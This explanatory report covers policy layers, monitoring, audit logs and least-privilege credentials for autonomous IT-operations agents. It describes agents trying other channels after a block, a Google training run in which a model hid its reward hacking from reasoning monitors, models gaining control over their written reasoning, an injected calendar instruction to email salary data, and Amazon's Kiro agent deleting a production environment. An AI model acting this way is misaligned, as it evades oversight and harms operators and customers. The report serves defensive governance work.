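# Inspecting and constraining autonomous AI agents in enterprise IT: policy layers, monitoring and their costs

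## Autonomous agents in IT operations and the parts of a policy layer

An AI agent is a language model that is given a task and uses software tools to carry out a series of actions it chooses. In IT operations, the work of keeping an organisation's computer systems running, those actions include reading logs, changing configurations, running commands and calling internal services. Companies now let agents do some of this with little supervision. They therefore have to decide how much authorised people can see of an agent's actions, the information it used and the reasons it gave. The extent to which they can see these things is the agent's inspectability. Companies also need to check the agent's actions against their own rules before those actions take effect. A policy layer is software that does this from outside the model.

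Large companies have adopted agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, conducted between May 4 and June 8, 2026. Forty percent of respondents at organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Respondents most often placed these agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The figures are self-reported, and "IT" covers help desks as well as production networks, so they can't be used to count the agents that can restart a server.

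### What an agent consists of

The model only produces text, so it cannot open a log file or restart anything by itself. A program around it, the harness, gives it the task and other context, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines the harness by its functions: it mediates between model output and external action, keeps state between model calls, constrains the choice of actions, and stores memory and recovery information outside the model. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Liu's definition is more useful for controlling an agent because it includes the program that runs the actions.

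*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) makes the same point by describing what happens when each part is missing. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without an interface to tools, the model can't perceive or change anything outside its context window. If nothing manages that window, old observations and tool outputs accumulate and bury the useful information.

Tools are the functions, commands and services that the harness offers to the model, such as a log search or a ticketing system. Credentials are the keys and tokens that those systems accept as proof of permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct.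 A valid credential shows that the caller may restart servers, but not that anyone with the authority to ask wanted this server restarted. Security researchers call the resulting fault a confused deputy, in which an intermediary acts with authority that the original requester may not have had.

The agent runs as a loop. In each round, the harness assembles the task, the tool descriptions and the history so far, shortening the history if it is too long, and sends them to the model. The model returns text, a tool request, or both. The harness extracts any tool request, applies any permission rules it has, runs the tool and adds the result to the history before calling the model again. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished, when it stops for input from a person, or when the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds. Every harness that Liu examined has such a limit,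 since a loop without one can drift or exhaust its budget long before an operator notices. The ordered steps the agent takes on one task are its action sequence, and the linked record of model calls, tool calls and results is a trace.

### An incident-remediation agent

For example, an agent might handle incidents for an online shop. During the night, a monitoring system alerts it that the checkout service is slow and some payments are failing. The agent reads the service's logs, which show memory use climbing for hours and a flood of requests from one block of internet addresses. It concludes that automated traffic is making the service run out of memory. It restarts the service, proposes a firewall change to block the addresses, and closes the ticket.

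Some steps are much riskier than others. Reading logs changes nothing, though it may expose customer data. A restart briefly interrupts service for customers. A wrong firewall rule can shut out customers or open the internal network to attackers, and it stays in force until somebody finds it.

Microsoft sells an autonomous operations agent for its Azure cloud called SRE Agent (for site reliability engineering). It automates incident response from triage to resolution and can manage network security groups, Azure's form of firewall rules. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent finds a service running slowly, restarts it without waiting for approval, and reports that memory use is back to normal. In review mode, an administrator would have had to approve the restart first. Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode and move to autonomous mode after gaining confidence in the pattern.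 However, incident response plans default to autonomous mode, so customers who want to follow this advice have to change the setting.

A conventional automation script could do part of this work, such as restarting the service whenever memory use stays above 90 percent for five minutes. A good script can also branch on a dozen conditions, so Microsoft's description of scripts as running the same action regardless of context is not quite accurate. But the script's author fixes every branch in advance, and a reviewer can read them all before the script runs. An agent uses a model to choose each next step at run time, based on what earlier steps returned, so the same symptom may lead to a restart one night and to extra capacity the next.

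Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a reviewer has no single behaviour to verify beforehand, because two runs of one agent on the same task may follow different sequences of steps. They have seen these sequences range from a handful of steps to thousands. An agent that can write code is even harder to control, because it might write a helper function that sends email directly and so bypasses the email tool that the company controls.

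A system can combine a script with an agent. Liu observes that many production systems run a fixed workflow and give the model freedom only at certain points within it. The online shop could have ordinary code open and close the ticket and leave only the diagnosis and the choice of remedy to the model. A reviewer can check every step handled by ordinary code in advance.

### One tool call, from proposal to record

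The harness and the tools need a common format for requests. A widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation. As the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, the harness asks each tool server for a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the expected parameters for each, and makes the list available to the model. The model then chooses. At the restart step of the example, the request that reaches the tool server might look like this:

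```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "restart_service",
    "arguments": {
      "service": "checkout-api",
      "environment": "production"
    }
  }
}
```

This is a tool call, a structured request to run a function, command or service with given arguments. The `id` matches the response to the request, and a real message also carries metadata such as the protocol version. The record doesn't include the diagnosis or the log lines behind it, so software that receives only this record can check whether the agent is allowed to restart `checkout-api` in production, but not whether a restart is a sensible response to the alert.

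The call is only data until some program executes it, and a policy layer depends on this separation between proposing an action and running it. *Agentao* (2026), a design for a harness with built-in rules, makes the separation explicit: the model may propose an action, and the runtime determines whether, how and under what constraints it runs.

A company could instead write its rules into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Microsoft tested this in an internal exercise with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and found a policy violation rate of 26.67 percent when written safety instructions were the only safeguard. The test was small, and Microsoft published the result while introducing its own policy layer, the Agent Governance Toolkit, in April 2026. Still, the result is consistent with Kaptein and colleagues' more general argument that instructions make a forbidden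 action less likely but don't block it.

MCP does not close the gap by itself. Microsoft noted in April that the protocol has no built-in policy check before a call executes. The July revision of the specification partly addresses this. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to implement access controls and recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. According to Surapani and colleagues, a server using the protocol's authorisation scheme validates the token and its scope on every request, but applies no policy to the arguments or to what the agent did earlier. A company that wants to restrict calls on either basis has to add its own rules.

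In a policy layer, the restart call first reaches an enforcement point, which holds it until there is a decision. An enforcement point on the network between the harness and its tools is called a gateway. Other positions are possible and give a different view of the agent's work. The enforcement point passes the call to the policy engine, together with the agent's identity and any other facts the rules need. The engine evaluates the rules and returns a decision, typically allow, deny or ask. One rule might permit this agent to restart listed services up to twice an hour while an incident ticket is open. Other rules may depend on earlier steps in the action sequence.

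This vocabulary is older than AI agents. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, draws on the institute's network security guidance and likewise separates the component that decides on access from the component that enforces the decision. This separation lets an administrator change a rule once, in the engine, and have the change apply at every enforcement point that consults it.

The policy layer allows the restart. The enforcement point releases the call, the tool server restarts the service, and the result goes back through the harness to the model. The policy layer also writes an entry to the audit log, a protected record of actions and policy decisions. Microsoft's toolkit records the attempted call, the decision and the outcome, and links the entries cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. *Agentao* gives every proposed call a stable identifier so that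 an investigator can match the permission decision to the tool's output, even where model providers represent tool calls differently.

The firewall proposal follows the same steps, but the engine returns ask, and the call waits for approval from a person or a checking model, a second model that judges whether the action should go ahead. Designs differ in how they handle a refusal. In the scheme of Kaptein and colleagues, a block ends the task and escalates the incident. Under MCP, a failed call can go back to the model as an error message so that the model can adjust and try again, and a policy layer can return its refusals in the same form. The shop's agent might then write its firewall proposal into the ticket for the morning shift. It might also try another channel, meaning another route to the same effect, such as a general shell command instead of the firewall tool.

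Checking only tool calls can miss what an agent does because, as *ActPlane* (2026) notes, a single call can run arbitrary scripts and touch many files. The name and arguments of `restart_service` describe its effect almost completely, but those of `run_command`, whose one argument is a script, describe very little. Microsoft's SRE Agent can run any operation that the Azure command line offers. A policy layer for such an agent needs either narrower tools or another enforcement point closer to the operating system.

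The policy layer can also make mistakes or become unavailable. A check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in shadow mode, in which the engine records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. When the engine is unavailable, the system can fail open and let actions through, or fail closed and stop them. Where regulation demands guarantees, they accept only failing closed. If the online shop's system fails closed during the night, the agent can't repair a broken checkout service, which stays broken until an engineer wakes up.

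### Seeing, stopping and reconstructing

Discussions of agent control often fail to distinguish between seeing what an agent does, stopping it, and reconstructing afterwards what it did. Liu, for instance, describes the stored record of a run as both a debugging aid and an audit log. In the remediation example, an engineer who watches the live trace sees the log lines and the stated diagnosis, which the tool call left out. But the engineer can't stop the restart, because it is over before they have finished reading.

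A policy layer can stop an action only if it has an enforcement point that holds the action before it runs. Kaptein and colleagues treat this as the most consequential choice in building the layer. A system that reviews logs after each step can raise an alert about a violation but can't prevent it. Sometimes log review is the only option, for example when a company rents an agent from a provider that exposes logs but offers no way to intercept actions.

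An auditor may have to reconstruct the decision months later, when a customer asks why the shop blocked its addresses. By then, a debugging trace may have expired or been altered. The auditor also needs the rules as they stood that night, so Kaptein and colleagues want the log to record which version of the policy was in force. They also insist that a policy always return the same result for the same inputs. With both requirements met, an auditor can rerun the decision and compare the results.

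Surapani and colleagues trace a constructed example through the policy layer. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. The assistant reads the calendar, which the rules allow, and then proposes to fetch the salary record and email it. The policy layer denies both calls because the task never included them and their arguments came from untrusted text. No component has to recognise the sentence as an attack. The layer records the denials, and the user can later confirm them or approve the action once. The remediation agent is exposed to the same attack because web server logs contain text written by outsiders, who can put instructions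 there as easily as in an invitation.

For a deployment as simple as the shop's, with one agent and preconfigured tools, Surapani and colleagues rate identity and enforcement as essential and audit as important for compliance. By their own reasoning, audit deserves a higher rating, because they also argue that nobody can contest an unexplained denial. An engineer who finds the firewall change blocked during an incident has to know which rule blocked it before deciding whether to override that rule.

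## Deciding how much of an agent must be open to inspection

Suppose an AI agent handles an incident overnight, and in the morning an engineer finds a closed ticket, a restarted checkout service and a new firewall rule. To judge whether the agent acted well, the engineer could ask for four kinds of evidence: what the agent did and what changed as a result, the information it had at the time, the reasoning it wrote down, and the computations inside the model. Different parties hold this evidence, and each kind helps answer a different question. A company that asks its supplier for "full transparency" without specifying which kinds it wants will probably get whichever is easiest to provide.

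### What there is to inspect, and who can see it

Evidence of an agent's actions and their effects is the easiest to obtain, and it shows what happened. The operator, the company that runs the agent, can record every tool call at the harness or at a gateway, and the systems that the agent changes usually keep their own logs. However, an action and its effect need separate evidence. A "success" response from a firewall shows that it accepted a new rule, but only its configuration and traffic log can show which visitors the rule blocked. If a vendor hosts the model, the vendor also receives the tool calls and any results that the harness returns to the model, but it doesn't learn about effects that the harness leaves out. An auditor sees only what the operator or the vendor provides.

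The information the agent had is the text that the harness assembled for the model in each round. With this text, an investigator can examine whether the decision was reasonable given the available evidence, and where a strange instruction came from. An operator with its own harness can store the text exactly as the model received it. Storing only the original logs is not enough, because the harness may have shortened them before passing them to the model. For example, the harness might drop a log line showing that the suspicious addresses belonged to a mobile phone network. Anyone who later read the full log would think the agent careless, although the model never received that line. A company that rents a finished agent may not see the assembled text at all, because the provider's harness assembles it.

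Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text records the reasons the model gave. The vendor of a hosted model has the raw text, but the operator often gets only a summary, and the auditor gets what the operator got. The explanation in the ticket is a separate output, which the agent writes after the restart. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that the same system may carry out an action and then generate the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify it.

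The model's internals, called activations, are the numbers it computes to produce each word. Whoever runs the model can record them, whether that is the vendor or, for a model with downloadable weights, possibly the operator. In principle, activations could show whether the model had detected something it never wrote down, such as a log line that looked planted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) mentions activations, alongside actions, as a possible basis for monitoring, but OpenAI has so far also relied on written reasoning. An on-call engineer can't read a diagnosis from a table of activations, and a customer of a hosted model has no access to them, so it makes little sense for a company to include them in its minimum requirements.

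### The case for requiring inspection

Much of the case for making agents open to inspection rests on accountability. Shi and DiFranzo use the governance scholar Mark Bovens's definition, under which an actor is accountable if it must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and require a correction. The people who need that forum may never have used the agent. A customer whose address the shop has blocked, for example, gave the agent no task and can't open its console. If the shop has no record of the decision, nobody there can explain it to the customer. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) applies the same priority to AI as a whole, arguing that gains in capability must not reduce scrutability.

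Fault-finding gives an operator a more selfish reason. Suppose the firewall rule shut out a mobile network's customers along with the automated traffic. The tool call would look the same under at least four explanations:

- The logs that reached the model were incomplete.
- The model had the right lines and misread them.
- The firewall tool widened the range of addresses it was given.
- The company's own rules allowed blocks that were far too large.

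Each fault needs a different repair. The stored information distinguishes the first explanation from the second, the firewall's configuration shows whether the range was widened, and the recorded policy decision shows whether a rule was too loose. The agent's written reasoning may contain the misreading, which would save the engineer some time. An engineer who has only the tool call has to guess the cause, and will quite likely blame the model.

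During an incident, the same records have to be available within minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and to trigger automated safeguards or human review before harm occurs. If the shop's agent has followed an instruction that an attacker planted in a web log, the engineer can stop the agent but still needs the records to find out which systems it has already changed and whether another agent has read the same log.

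All three arguments support access to an agent's actions and the information behind them. Only fault-finding benefits much from access to the agent's written reasoning, and none of the three arguments depends on access to the model's internals.

### International principles and European law

Researchers, AI developers and government safety institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety. The resulting guidance, from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under its auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Under the guidance, developers of agents should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log reasoning traces, including the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved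 information influenced its decisions. Companies that deploy agents should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs from tampering and use them for alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the audit trail coherent across them.

A separate principle, legibility, is that people should be able to understand the agent's decisions. A 40,000-line trace may be enough to reconstruct what the agent did but useless to a manager who must decide by noon whether to remove a firewall rule.

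The guidance has no legal force. Many operators can't supply the reasoning traces it calls for, since the vendor may keep the raw text. The guidance also acknowledges research which found that such traces don't always match the reasoning that produced an answer.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires part of this for the systems it classes as high-risk, and four of its articles are relevant here.

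Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. The article does not require anyone to keep a model's written reasoning or its activations.

Article 14, on human oversight, says the people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A live view of the trace would therefore not satisfy the article unless those people could also intervene.

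As adopted, Article 19 requires the provider, roughly the party that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If customers take more than six months to discover a wrong decision, a company may have reason to keep some records for longer.

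These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four articles. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, also gives the December 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, while some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

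The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether these duties apply to an agent depends on its intended use. The high-risk areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For infrastructure, the Act covers safety components. Its recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity, but list fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. The shop's agent, which restarts a checkout service and blocks addresses, is therefore probably not high-risk. An agent that manages fire alarms in a data centre may well be, and so may a help-desk agent that assigns tickets according to individual employees' behaviour or scores their performance, since the employment category covers both uses. A company that builds such an agent and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, and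 has the duties of both.

For most agents in IT operations, then, the AI Act gives no direct reason to keep a log, but data protection law may. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that discovers a breach of personal data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours and, where possible, say roughly how many people it affects. A company that doesn't know which customer records its agent read will struggle to estimate that number.

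### Personal data, withheld reasoning and false assurance

The GDPR is also grounds for objecting to full inspection. A trace of the shop's agent copies whatever the agent read, which may include customers' names and addresses, passwords that an application logged by mistake, and colleagues' messages, and every copy has to be protected. Employees have reason to worry too, because a record of an agent's work is often a record of theirs. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how people work, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance.

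Shi and DiFranzo reply that a company can keep one record and give each role a limited view of it, linked by a common action identifier. A developer might see the whole sequence of steps, and an auditor the permissions and policy versions. The blocked customer would see only the action that affected them, the reason given for it and whom to ask for a correction. Retention periods could depend on the type of action, and the company could preserve more once a dispute begins. This answers much of the objection, but if the shop strips personal data from its traces, it may also remove the planted sentence that misled its agent, for example one hidden in a name field. Keeping an original that few people can open, with a short expiry date, seems safer than keeping only a redacted copy. European law also allows for this balance, because the six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 does not apply where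 data protection law provides otherwise.

The operator also can't inspect what the vendor won't release. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason, and a rival could train its own model on the raw text. For safety, OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, so it did not want to train the model to make its reasoning please readers. A vendor that had to publish all the reasoning would be under pressure to train its model that way.

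The safety argument has some force as a reason to keep raw reasoning from the general public, but it does not extend to auditors. A contract could require the vendor to store the raw text for an agreed period and release it to a named investigator after a serious incident. A company that needs more can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines and store the reasoning itself, but it then has to pay for the hardware and do without vendors' closed models. In either case, a company that runs its own harness can record actions and information without the vendor's help.

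The objection that logs give false assurance is harder to answer with a contract. A company that can replay every step may feel in control even if nobody could have stopped the step or knows how to repair its effects. Shi and DiFranzo looked for signs of this imbalance in 63 public documents about agents released since 2020. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other items, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder judged how clearly each document showed the functions of the harness.

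Under the coding rules, a checkpoint was clearly present only if the document described a pause, check or request for approval before a consequential action. A general statement about keeping a human in the loop counted as partial unless it made the timing and type of action clear. A validator had to be separate from the component that acted or use meaningfully different evidence. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a feedback form without a review process did not count as a way to contest an action.

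| Function in the 63 documents | Clearly present | Partly present | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The only clear case of contestability came from general work on AI design and was not tied to a particular agent. In both groups of documents, more items clearly showed traces than checkpoints. Among the 46 research papers, 28 clearly showed traces and 5 clearly showed checkpoints, compared with 9 and 1 among the other 17 items. An automated text search found a similar imbalance, with an average hit rate of 0.49 for vocabulary about tools and traces and 0.11 for vocabulary about checkpoints, rollback and appeals.

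The headline contrast of 40 against 1 may overstate the gap. If partial cases count too, traces appear in 60 documents, checkpoints in 46 and contestability in 29. The selection rule also favoured one side, because a document was included only if it showed at least one mechanism through which the agent acts. Nobody repeated the coding independently. Shi and DiFranzo stress that they measured what the public can see, and that companies may have controls they don't describe. Their audit therefore can't show how many deployed agents lack a checkpoint. It does suggest that a buyer who relies on public documents will learn a fair amount about what an agent can do and what it records, but much less about who can stop it.

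None of this is a reason to keep fewer logs. Shi and DiFranzo recommend following one consequential action through permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. For the shop's firewall rule, a company would ask who gave the agent authority over these addresses, what the agent changed and where the evidence is. It would also ask whether anything could have stopped the rule before it took effect, who checked it and on what evidence, how someone can remove it, and how a blocked customer can reach that person. A company that can answer the questions about evidence very well may still have no answer to the one about the customer.

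Whether a review prevents harm depends partly on when it happens. Coding agents often leave a complete record of their edits, and a person reviews the edits before they enter the main version of the program. Shi and DiFranzo point out that this review comes too late if one of the agent's commands has already exposed a password or its tests have called an outside service.

### How far written reasoning can be relied on

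Access to an agent's written reasoning is worth demanding only if the reasoning is informative, and there is good evidence that it often is. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025), monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Models also became easier to monitor as they reasoned at greater length. These results give operators a reason to keep the reasoning text wherever the vendor supplies it.

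That advantage could disappear in two ways. A model might become able to solve hard problems without writing down most of the steps, or to control what it writes and leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. The second seemed unlikely in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control. The paper treated this weakness as a safeguard.

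By November, OpenAI's researchers were less reassuring. Their study of the model lifecycle used these two abilities as proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to model architecture also improved this ability. Control over the written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, or with training on text generated by other models. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect, and an ability to hide reasoning is not evidence that a model does hide it. Still, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make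 AI systems monitorable are weakening.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's Astra model, reports that monitoring the model's reasoning is substantially less effective than it was for the company's Sol model. Astra can do much more than Sol without writing out its steps, and it has much better control over the steps it does write. According to the commentary, OpenAI attributes this to greater general capability and denies that it came from changes in architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. If OpenAI is right, vendors can't avoid the problem simply by taking care during training.

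Careless training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. If the developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut, the model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or it may learn to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

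Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grading process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

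As a rough estimate, if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts the model didn't mention in its reasoning would rise from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted the admissions would see a slight improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

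This was one small run, and Google did not use it in any production model. OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would degrade the reasoning, which is compatible with Google's result, but it is unclear how much pressure that would take.

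Training may also be able to make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models to make their reasoning more useful to a monitor, and reports improvements across several settings, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. It does not establish how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

Their paper also distinguishes three ways this kind of monitoring can fail: the reasoning omits the relevant information, includes it in a form nobody can follow, or states it clearly but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. An operator can replace a bad monitor. The other two failures originate in the model, and a customer of a hosted service can address them only by choosing a different model.

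Even that choice is difficult, because a vendor may not know how its own model compares. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its written reasoning, stronger than that of any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures such control did not exist yet. An operator that relies on written reasoning should therefore look for new test results whenever the vendor changes the model.

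An agent's written reasoning can provide good grounds for stopping it, but is a poor basis for letting a dangerous action through. An approver should stop the shop's agent, for example, if it writes that it will skip the check on who owns the addresses because the check is slow. At the end of Google's run, almost two thirds of the model's shortcuts were still mentioned in its reasoning, so reading the text would have caught many of them. An approver who took the absence of anything suspicious as a sign of good conduct would have missed the rest. Some designers go further and build checking models that never see the agent's reasoning.

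### The least inspection the remediation agent needs

Shi and DiFranzo propose that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should need before it runs. They would judge how repairable an action is by its consequences, not by whether the command has an "undo". A shop can delete a firewall rule in seconds, but it can't recover the orders it lost while the rule was in force. An agent may use the same tool to block a few addresses temporarily and to open the internal network to the outside. The temporary block is reversible enough for most purposes, but closing the network again doesn't retrieve data that an attacker has copied.

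Similarly, restarting a service brings it back but erases the contents of its memory, which an engineer may need to find the cause of the problem. The agent should save a copy first if it can.

The table applies the rule to the shop's agent. It does not require access to the model's internals. For written reasoning, the assumption is that the operator keeps whatever the vendor supplies, within the limits of data protection law.

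| Type of action | Least record to keep | Least inspection before the action runs | Use of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, such as a search of the checkout service's logs | The agent's identity, the task, the query, the source and the time, with a way to recover the text that the model received | An automatic check that the agent may read this source; no human review | Optional, for finding faults |
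| Reversible change, such as a restart or a temporary block on a few addresses | All of the above, plus the exact arguments, the policy decision, and the state before and after as the changed system itself reports it | An automatic check of the arguments and of the way to undo the change; a person can review the result afterwards | Useful for finding faults; a warning sign should pause the agent |
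| Irreversible change, such as deleting data, emailing customers or opening the internal network | All of the above, plus who or what approved the action and the evidence the approver saw | Independent approval based on the exact change, the people and records affected, and the original evidence, not only the agent's summary | A warning sign is a reason to refuse; the absence of one is no reason to approve |

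## Limiting credentials and choosing where the checks sit

An automatic check on a restart or a firewall change is of little use if the agent can bypass it. A company can limit what the agent's credentials allow and place enforcement points where the agent's actions have to pass through them. Starting with the credentials makes sense because a limit on a credential applies whichever channel the agent uses. For example, a firewall accepts or rejects a request according to its credential, whether the request came from a tool call or a script.

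### A separate identity with few permissions

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an engineer's password or run it under the engineer's account. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this as already common. If the shop's agent restarts the checkout service under an engineer's account, the service's log names the engineer, and an investigator may not be able to tell which of the two did it. The agent also inherits every permission the engineer has, including any left over from old jobs. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

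Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommend in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. An engineer can then shut out a misbehaving agent by revoking its key, without locking out a colleague during an incident.

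A separate identity does little good if it comes with broad permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. As an example of excessive access, the agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. An insider who has no right to touch the firewall logs asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up those logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. The guidance therefore recommends that agents have no write access to logs.

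For the shop's remediation agent, least privilege might look like this:

| Task | Credential the agent receives | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Read access to the checkout service's logs | Until the incident closes |
| Restart the service | Permission to restart `checkout-api` in production, and nothing else | A few minutes, while the ticket is open |
| Propose a firewall change | Permission to add a proposal to a queue; a separate program applies approved proposals with its own credential | Until the incident closes |
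| Change backups, the audit log or its own permissions | None | Never issued |

The time limits matter because many credentials, such as ordinary API keys, work for anyone who holds them. Fisher and Galluzzo note that these keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some newer schemes tie a token to a secret held by the program that received it, so a copied token is useless on its own. Where a service doesn't support this, a short lifetime at least ensures that a forgotten token stops working. It does little to prevent mistakes during the task, since a token that lasts five minutes still gives an agent plenty of time to delete something.

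An expiry date also has no effect if the software reuses the result of an earlier permission check. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against checking permissions once, when the agent starts, and relying on that result afterwards. In the shop's case, permission to restart the service should lapse when the ticket closes, so the policy layer has to check the ticket's status at each request.

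An agent working in staging, the copy of the system where engineers test changes before they reach customers, should also have no credentials that work in production. Backups should be kept under a different account from the data they protect, where none of the agent's credentials can delete them. Neither measure is new or specific to AI, but companies often skip them for convenience, and human staff have usually been careful enough that this hasn't mattered.

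The hard part is deciding what access an agent needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, but they leave the question open. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments on the project, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI).

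The question is easy for the shop's agent, which needs three permissions. It is much harder for a general troubleshooting agent, because the cause of a fault could lie in any of a hundred systems. Such an agent could start with read access and request a short-lived credential for each change. This limits the agent only if something independent evaluates each request, because software that grants every request automatically gives the agent broad access.

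The six agencies are more cautious than most companies now selling agents. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. Under that advice, the shop's agent might restart a service, but it should not hold a credential that lets it change the firewall.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. Citing four people familiar with the matter, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make.

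The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the rest of the newspaper's account. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee also described another outage, involving the company's Amazon Q Developer tool, and called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

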